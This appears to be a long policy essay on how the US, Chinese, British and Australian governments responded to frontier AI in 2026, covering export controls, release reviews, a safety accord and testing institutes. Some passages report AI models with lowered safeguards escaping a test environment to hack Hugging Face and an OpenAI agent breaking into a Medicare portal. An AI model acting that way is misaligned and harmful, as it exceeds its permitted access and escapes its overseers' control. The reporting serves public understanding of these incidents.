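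The government gave few reasons. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports said an American company prompted the letter by telling senior officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence would exploit the models.

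Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

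Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. But their process doesn't suggest that they weighed the decision carefully. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Trump had just given the NSA's director the job of judging which models had dangerous hacking abilities, yet Commerce took the year's strongest action against a model without a formal review involving the NSA.

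The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model counts as receiving controlled technology. A user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

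Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. But the rules on deemed exports leave out the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. On that precedent, access isn't an export merely because someone could use it to extract the technology.

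Lutnick's letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Biden's officials had written a rule that put the weights of advanced models under export control, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, saying it burdened innovation.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Three days later, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable returned the next day with tighter safeguards, nineteen days after Anthropic switched it off.

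### Choosing who gets a model first

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. It had planned to launch the model openly, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

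CNBC reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations that received their most advanced cybersecurity models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, the labs had chosen these organisations themselves. The White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

Many technology companies had backed Trump because they expected him to leave them alone. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry now missed Biden's approach. Under Biden, companies could at least read the rules they had to follow, and they kept control of their release dates.

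By contrast, the administration reportedly finished the framework promised in the June order in early August and kept it secret. In September the legal group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In a coalition letter a week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in November.

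Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a public hacking test would help people train models to pass it or show attackers what to look for. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test classified and publishing a simpler threshold, so that developers would at least know whether the review applied to them. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism and gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. Without published rules, outsiders would find it very hard to show whether this had happened.

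### The incidents that release rules missed

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test them in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and got out. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents.

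Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts attention from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They also point out that governments were focused on the terms of public release, while this failure happened inside a lab. Even if OpenAI had fully followed the June order, the government might not have received the models until after they had broken into Hugging Face.

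Officials then took an interest in what happened inside the companies. According to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), the White House was working with them in early August on safety measures that neither side made public, while members of Congress attacked the White House's "ad-hoc" strategy.

The public result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). These include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking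 into others "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

The accord addressed the problem the June order had missed, but it was a much weaker instrument. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start. Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows for later laws or regulations.

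Kupor and other officials think securities law could give audits force even though they are voluntary. Curi reports that they expect outside audits and direct reports to company boards to rival ordinary government oversight. If an auditor tells a board that the company's safety controls don't work and the company assures investors that they do, the investors can sue. That could deter companies from misleading shareholders, but it wouldn't protect the public from dangerous models, because a company that disclosed a serious risk could carry on. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

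In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Kupor told Curi that the Force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies, which could leave AI policy about as scattered as before.

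PBS News reported in November that Commerce's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was reporting informally to the White House, and that this had raised concerns about its independence. The shorter route could get warnings to the White House faster, but it could also make testers reluctant to give warnings that the president's staff don't want to hear, much as Turner once deferred to Carter about the Soviet leader.

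In December the Force set deadlines for the accord's promises. Reuters reported that the six companies (SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which it owns) would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have an official standard.

### Two camps that both want to win

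Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encouraged oversight that included Commerce's model reviews, which by October had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The June order fits their reported role, since it made the treasury secretary one of three officials responsible for designing the review framework and put him in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. Banks are obvious targets for hackers, so a treasury secretary has reasons to worry about Mythos that are unrelated to AGI.

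Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael fear that new rules would cause delay and reduce competition among frontier companies, presumably because a few large labs could cope with rules that smaller ones couldn't.

Bessent's camp is more willing than Michael's to delay a model's release, but the two camps do not divide over whether the state should have power over AI. Michael's own department had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models. An official can want companies to release models as fast as possible and also want the armed forces to use them without conditions, because both help give the United States an advantage over China. Neither camp has publicly proposed taking over a lab.

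Lutnick doesn't fit neatly into either camp. His letter restricted AI far more than anything Bessent had publicly supported, even though the Commerce Department had recently boasted of removing such restrictions. Allison's account of government as a set of offices explains this fairly well, since Commerce runs export controls and so treated a worrying model as an export.

### What moved officials

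Models' demonstrated hacking ability best explains the June order. Models improved steadily throughout 2025 while officials mostly removed rules. Then, within about two months of Anthropic's announcement that Mythos could find serious flaws by itself, Trump signed an order that dealt almost entirely with hacking. Officials didn't have to change their minds about AGI, which the order never mentions, to see a model that can break into a bank as a problem.

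This is also evidence that governments can act before a disaster, since nobody had used Mythos to shut down a power grid. But a hacking demonstration is unusually easy for officials to understand, because the NSA already employs people who find software flaws and can check a company's claims. Officials would have much more trouble checking a claim that a model was deceiving its developers or could automate AI research.

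The incidents from July onwards explain the accord better than they explain anything before it. The accord's promise about unintended hacking seems to respond directly to them. The government reacted less forcefully to these incidents than to Mythos, even though they caused actual harm and the harm from Mythos was only potential. This is perhaps partly because officials already had a familiar tool for keeping technology from foreigners but none for supervising experiments inside a company.

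Rivalry with China was used to argue both for and against government restrictions on AI. Fear of Chinese military intelligence helped to justify the export directive, while the wish to stay ahead of China was an argument for short reviews and few rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that holding back American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs. Since rivalry can explain both restricting a model and restoring it two weeks later, it is a poor explanation of either decision by itself.

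Public anxiety about AI probably affected the accord's timing and publicity, but it seems to have led to some promises and no slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, then took questions on the White House driveway with the chief executives standing behind him. The same day, he repeated his support for building data centres quickly, although local opposition to them was a problem for his party.

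The influence of lobbying is harder to trace. The cut from 90 days to 30 gave the industry part of what it wanted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, but GPT-5.6 was still delayed. Some observers suspected that officials singled out Anthropic because of the February dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that a grudge wasn't the whole explanation, although OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order after its launch.

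Economic stakes had little effect on these controls. Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and his administration treats it as a source of growth, but none of the year's main restrictions was a response to job losses. Ding and Dafoe had found that American export rules define "strategic" by military use, and the official response to Mythos followed the same pattern.

### The labs ask for rules

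Anthropic was withdrawing its best models when it issued its statement of 12 June. Alongside its complaint, the company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked that Congress create that power by law, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Others in the industry went further. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Developers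 would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry shaping its regulation for its own benefit, often by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. A start-up with forty employees can't easily pay for audits and resident evaluators the way a company that hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion can. Congress could deal with this by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

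The charge of capture fits the waiting period less well. The developer with the strongest model gains most from using it immediately to build a better one, so a compulsory wait would hurt that developer more than it would hurt a competitor a year behind. Anthropic may also want a law for a selfish reason other than capture. After a private letter cost it nineteen days of sales, any company would prefer rules it could read and decisions it could challenge in court.

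Companies can capture a voluntary system too. Under the June order, officials and developers jointly choose who gets early access to a model, using rules the public can't see. A smaller security company left off the list wouldn't know whether it had failed a test or lacked connections at a leading lab. Sacks's objection therefore also supports publishing the existing framework.

### How far up the ladder

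Several of the year's measures were stronger in practice than on paper.

| Measure | Status on paper | Rung it reached in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, February | A judgement about a supplier | Contracting, under heavy pressure |
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary access before release | Testing before release |
| National security memorandum, June | Instructions to departments that buy AI | Contracting |
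| Export directive, 12–30 June | A licence requirement for foreign users | Power to block release, though used after it |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June–8 July | A company's response to a request | Power to delay release |
| Approval of partner lists, July | Voluntary cooperation | Power to restrict release |
| Accord of 29 September and its deadlines | Promises | Voluntary commitments |

None of these measures comes close to meeting Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project, which requires the government to have both authority over training and a model it can use as it likes. Anthropic was free to keep training new models throughout the nineteen days when it couldn't offer its best ones to customers. The June order gives the government temporary access, with limits on use and disclosure that protect the developer's intellectual property.

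The Pentagon has come closest to meeting the requirement of possession. It runs models from several companies on its own classified networks, and the June memorandum is meant to stop suppliers from switching them off or changing them. No part of the government gained authority over training in 2026. Amodei, the head of a lab, made the clearest proposal to give it some. His law wouldn't meet the test either, because it would let the government block training but not order it. But combined with a requirement to hand finished models to the Pentagon, it could bring the government fairly close to leading a Manhattan Project for AI, even though nobody had called it one.

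These events fit the early steps of Aschenbrenner's timetable, which included frightening demonstrations and a darker mood in Washington by about 2026, but they look more like the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke predicted. Officials limited a lab's customers, one of the methods of control Cheng and Katzke had listed. The June delays departed slightly from their prediction that Washington wouldn't slow American AI without a deal with China, but only releases were held up, not research.

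### Licensing or cooperation?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the case at greater length for the liberal Center for American Progress. Officials set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets early access and, in the case of GPT-5.6, decided when the public could have it. The directive against Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if officials were unhappy. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

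The administration says companies are cooperating by choice. The June order bars the use of its review section to create a mandatory licence, and no statute requires developers to submit models to the NSA. Conner sees a stark contradiction between the order's licensing clause and the export directive. The two conflict politically but are legally compatible, because the clause limits only what the review section authorises. A later section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them.

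Conner is closer to the truth about what a large lab can do. After 12 June, OpenAI knew that officials were willing to make a company's best product unavailable with one letter on a Friday evening, whether or not a court would later find the letter lawful. That made a request two weeks later hard to refuse. But this power is fairly narrow. Its known uses have involved a handful of companies and models with advanced hacking ability, and both delays ended within three weeks.

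"Licensing" also suggests a more orderly process than the one Anthropic went through. A licence normally gives its holder some assurance that it can keep selling the product. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before Fable's launch to test the model's safeguards, but this gave it no such assurance, and the Commerce Department stopped the model shortly after release.

By early December, no leading lab was publicly known to have tried to release a covered model against the government's wishes. Such a release would make the disagreement easier to settle. If officials did nothing, the administration's description would look much more accurate. If they sent another export letter, a court might have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

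## China, Britain and other governments

The US government could restrict frontier AI in 2026 because the leading labs were American companies subject to American law. China is one of the few other governments in that position, and well before Mythos it held more formal power over its AI companies than Washington did over American ones. Britain has some of the best AI testers in any government, but no leading lab is British-owned. Australia learned in September that an American company's AI had broken into a government website almost three months earlier.

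### What Chinese leaders say AI is for

China's leaders noticed AI early. In July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, the State Council (China's cabinet) published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. In April 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of AGI. At its study session on AI two years later, Xi Jinping emphasised home-grown chips and software, practical applications, and keeping AI safe and controllable.

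The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, public services and many other areas. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The priorities for the new Five-Year Plan are similar. The People's Daily article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen Zhimin 陈志敏, 2026) lists them as core theory, chips, cloud platforms, industrial data and cheaper AI for small firms.

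In July 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, China had met its 2030 target about four years early. He also called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control".

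Official warnings grew stronger that autumn. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026), on the challenges of global AI governance. The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival.

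*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers took it as the journal's own view, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Qing Yuan also uses the shared danger to criticise unilateral export controls, so the warning served a diplomatic purpose whether or not China's leaders believe it. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), which at least suggests that nobody had ordered a retraction.

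Three days after the *Qiushi* article, Xi met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs notes that China's short official record adds little detail.

### Control without nationalization

Beijing can influence a lab without owning it. The Party has committees inside most large private companies, and the state sometimes buys a tiny stake that comes with a say in management. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board.

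Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI models that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and then register the models with the internet regulator. China could therefore legally block releases almost three years before the US government improvised a similar power from an export rule. But the Chinese assessment concentrates on content, especially political content such as answers about Tiananmen Square, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking into power stations.

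The Chinese state also has some control over which chips companies buy and where AI researchers travel. In 2025 regulators reportedly discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, to help domestic suppliers. According to press reports that year, officials advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. These travel measures suggest that officials see AI researchers as strategic assets.

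Most of these powers came from the Party's wish to control information and large companies, not from a theory about AGI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart more than it fears rogue agents. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. China is therefore strong evidence that a state can control its labs without believing that superintelligence is near.

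### Does Beijing believe in AGI?

Specialists disagree about whether Chinese leaders expect AI to be transformative in the way American labs do. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025) argues that they do. It cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the AI Plus plan, which it says tie frontier models to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. It also describes a system in which state bodies, elite labs and companies work together.

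CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says China is funding several routes to AGI, including large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired systems, and "embodied" AI that learns through robots and other machines in the physical world. Someone looking only for one enormous data centre could therefore miss part of the effort.

The companies' ambitions are clearer. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both call AGI their goal. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI.

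On the other side, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that most of the influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that probably wouldn't be enough. Top leaders hadn't made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. AEI, an American think tank, found similar doubts at the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body. Some delegates had supported an AGI "moonshot" one year, but most considered AGI a distant goal the next.

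In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between an imaginary believer and sceptic, the believer cites the Politburo's 2023 wording. The sceptic replies that an earlier AI "megaproject" cost only about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects.

The sceptics have the better case about the leadership, at least up to 2025. The AI Plus milestones that the Jamestown Foundation cites are mostly targets for using AI, which a government could adopt without expecting AGI. The Politburo's phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a program that only recognises faces. A government that expected AGI within three years would probably want every good chip it could get, including Nvidia's. Discouraging purchases makes more sense for a government that expects the contest to last for decades.

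Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as something to add to every industry. American debates assume AGI is coming and treat each new result as a clue to how close it is, while China's leaders don't start from that assumption. Chinese officials disagree with Americans about where AI is going, but that doesn't mean they understand it less. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries rise by spreading technologies widely, Chinese officials may understand the economic stakes better than Washington does.

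Almost all of this is inferred from documents that the Chinese state chose to publish. Outsiders can't follow an argument inside the Politburo the way they can follow one in Washington, where Congress can question an export official in public and a company can sue over the official's letter. Chinese companies' statements don't settle the matter either. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* notes that even people within one Chinese company often lack a shared definition of AGI, and that outsiders fill the gaps with assumptions, sometimes including a hidden Manhattan Project.

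*AI 2027* described China starting to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. There is no public evidence that this happened, but it could have been done in secret, as Stalin's restart of uranium research was in 1942. The best reason to doubt a huge secret project is that China has much less computing power than the United States, so the project would probably have to take chips from companies that are visibly still using them.

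### Britain's testers

Britain hired people who could examine AI models directly, to reduce its reliance on second-hand knowledge. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave a new AI taskforce £100 million and let it recruit from the leading labs. That November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

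The money covered more than a year, but it was far more than the institute's American counterpart received. It gave the British government an unusually good view of the technology. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a March 2026 report from the National Cyber Security Centre on how well models could carry out a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65.

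On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have found those models less helpful for such an attack.

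British officials had a measured estimate of a Chinese model's hacking ability within a week of its release. They had assessed it about as well as any government could, but had no power to stop a company in Beijing from publishing the weights a few days later.

British ministers have used such findings mostly to give advice. The National Cyber Security Centre tells defenders to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers, and has published plans for a "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that find weaknesses and defend systems. In June 2026 it and the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to RIMPA (2026), an Australian records-management association.

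Ministers have been slower to regulate the labs. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. That may have made ministers cautious, because a lab that resents a new law could send its next model late or not at all.

Foreign ownership also limits what the British government could take over. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google bought the company in 2014, seven years before Parliament passed a dedicated law for blocking such sales on national security grounds. Ministers could still regulate what DeepMind does in Britain. If they tried to take it over, they would get the local offices of an American company whose models and computing power are largely elsewhere.

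### When Washington switched the models off

When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, allied governments and businesses lost them too, without warning or any contractual remedy. Biden's short-lived rule on model weights had given eighteen close allies preferential access, but Trump's directive at first made no exception for them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron publicly warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

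Most countries can't afford to build a national AI model and keep it competitive with the leading ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. At that rate, a government that raised enough money to match today's best model would need four to twelve times as much to match the best one two years later. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control where models run, who uses them and what happens to the data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

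They compare the position with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. AI will be harder to duplicate because a language model becomes obsolete much sooner than a navigation satellite, which is still useful ten years after launch.

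A quicker hedge is to download a model and run it domestically. Zhou Li's (周力, 2026) Chinese essay on AI governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes Europe as adopting Chinese open models, among others, to avoid depending on one American supplier. Nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry already has. But a ministry that relies on Chinese models depends on Beijing's decisions instead of Washington's, because China could restrict its companies' future models and leave the ministry with an ageing one.

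If a dependent state does little, that is therefore poor evidence that its officials don't understand the stakes. A French minister might agree entirely with Aschenbrenner's essay and still have only diplomacy, procurement and a much smaller national lab to work with.

### An email in Canberra

Australian officials had thought about frontier AI before the Medicare breach became public. The government's Protective Security Policy Framework described it as an "anticipated step change in capability" that would make old security weaknesses much more dangerous, and advised agencies to fix those weaknesses. Agencies didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to the advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026). This advice was sensible, and it also suited Australia because the country had no frontier lab.

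Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending without the usual safeguards, hacks a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that is meant for security tips from the public.
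- **11 September:** Staff find the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the flaw.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learn of the incident, nine days after the email.

OpenAI was responsible for about 83 of the 92 days it took for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office. But the other nine days show how a government can receive a warning without noticing it. The person checking the inbox took the email for a report of one more software flaw. OpenAI had found no sign that its agent had accessed patients' records, so the damage mattered far less than the fact that an AI had broken in by itself.

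The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, reached much the same conclusion. Australia had good procedures for malicious hacking, but they weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this incident was new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

Australia's political response was quick once it began. In October, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to members of parliament. By 10 November the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents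 quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials are also considering making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

This is one of the clearest cases of a warning shot producing proposed legislation, although the government already planned new AI rules and won't introduce them until 2027. The incident also changed the government's view of what it needed. The review recommends using AI more in cyber defence, exchanging staff with frontier labs, and encouraging those labs to do research in Australia to give the government more leverage over them. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was also considering stricter oversight of data centres.

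### What separates the cases

| Government | Technical staff | Ownership of leading labs | Perceived rivalry | Main response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A testing centre and the NSA's hackers | Private American companies | China, in nearly every policy debate | Delayed or stopped models from two labs |
| China | State labs and universities, but outsiders know little about who advises the top leaders | Mostly private Chinese companies, some with state investors | The United States, especially over chips | Kept its existing controls, spread AI and warned of danger |
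| Britain | A well-funded institute that tests models itself | American, even for the lab based in London | Hostile hackers more than a race to AGI | Published tests and advice |
| Australia | A new institute that learned of the breach nine days after the email | No frontier lab | Little direct part in the race | Proposed a regulator and penalties |

Whether a country has its own AI labs best explains how much control its government has over AI. Britain's testers probably understand frontier models better than most American officials do, but only the US government could cut off Britain's access to Fable. Technical staff seem to matter more for noticing developments and judging their importance. Britain had test results for Kimi K3 within a week, while Australia took nine days to get an email to the right people, although testing a publicly announced model is easier than recognising an unexpected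 incident.

Rivalry seems to make governments less willing to slow AI down. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published by China's state-run Global Times, Chen Qingrui (2026) reported that Beijing rejected the American calls for a slowdown and that Trump, asked about slowing or regulating the industry, said the United States led China and he wanted to keep it that way. Australia can propose tougher rules partly because it has no lead in AI to protect.

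It's hard to tell from only four governments whether having strong labs or facing a rival shaped their policies, because the two with strong labs of their own, the United States and China, also see each other as rivals. American officials hurriedly adapted old powers to control AI after a model frightened them, whereas China's leaders had most of their powers in place before they had a comparable model to fear.
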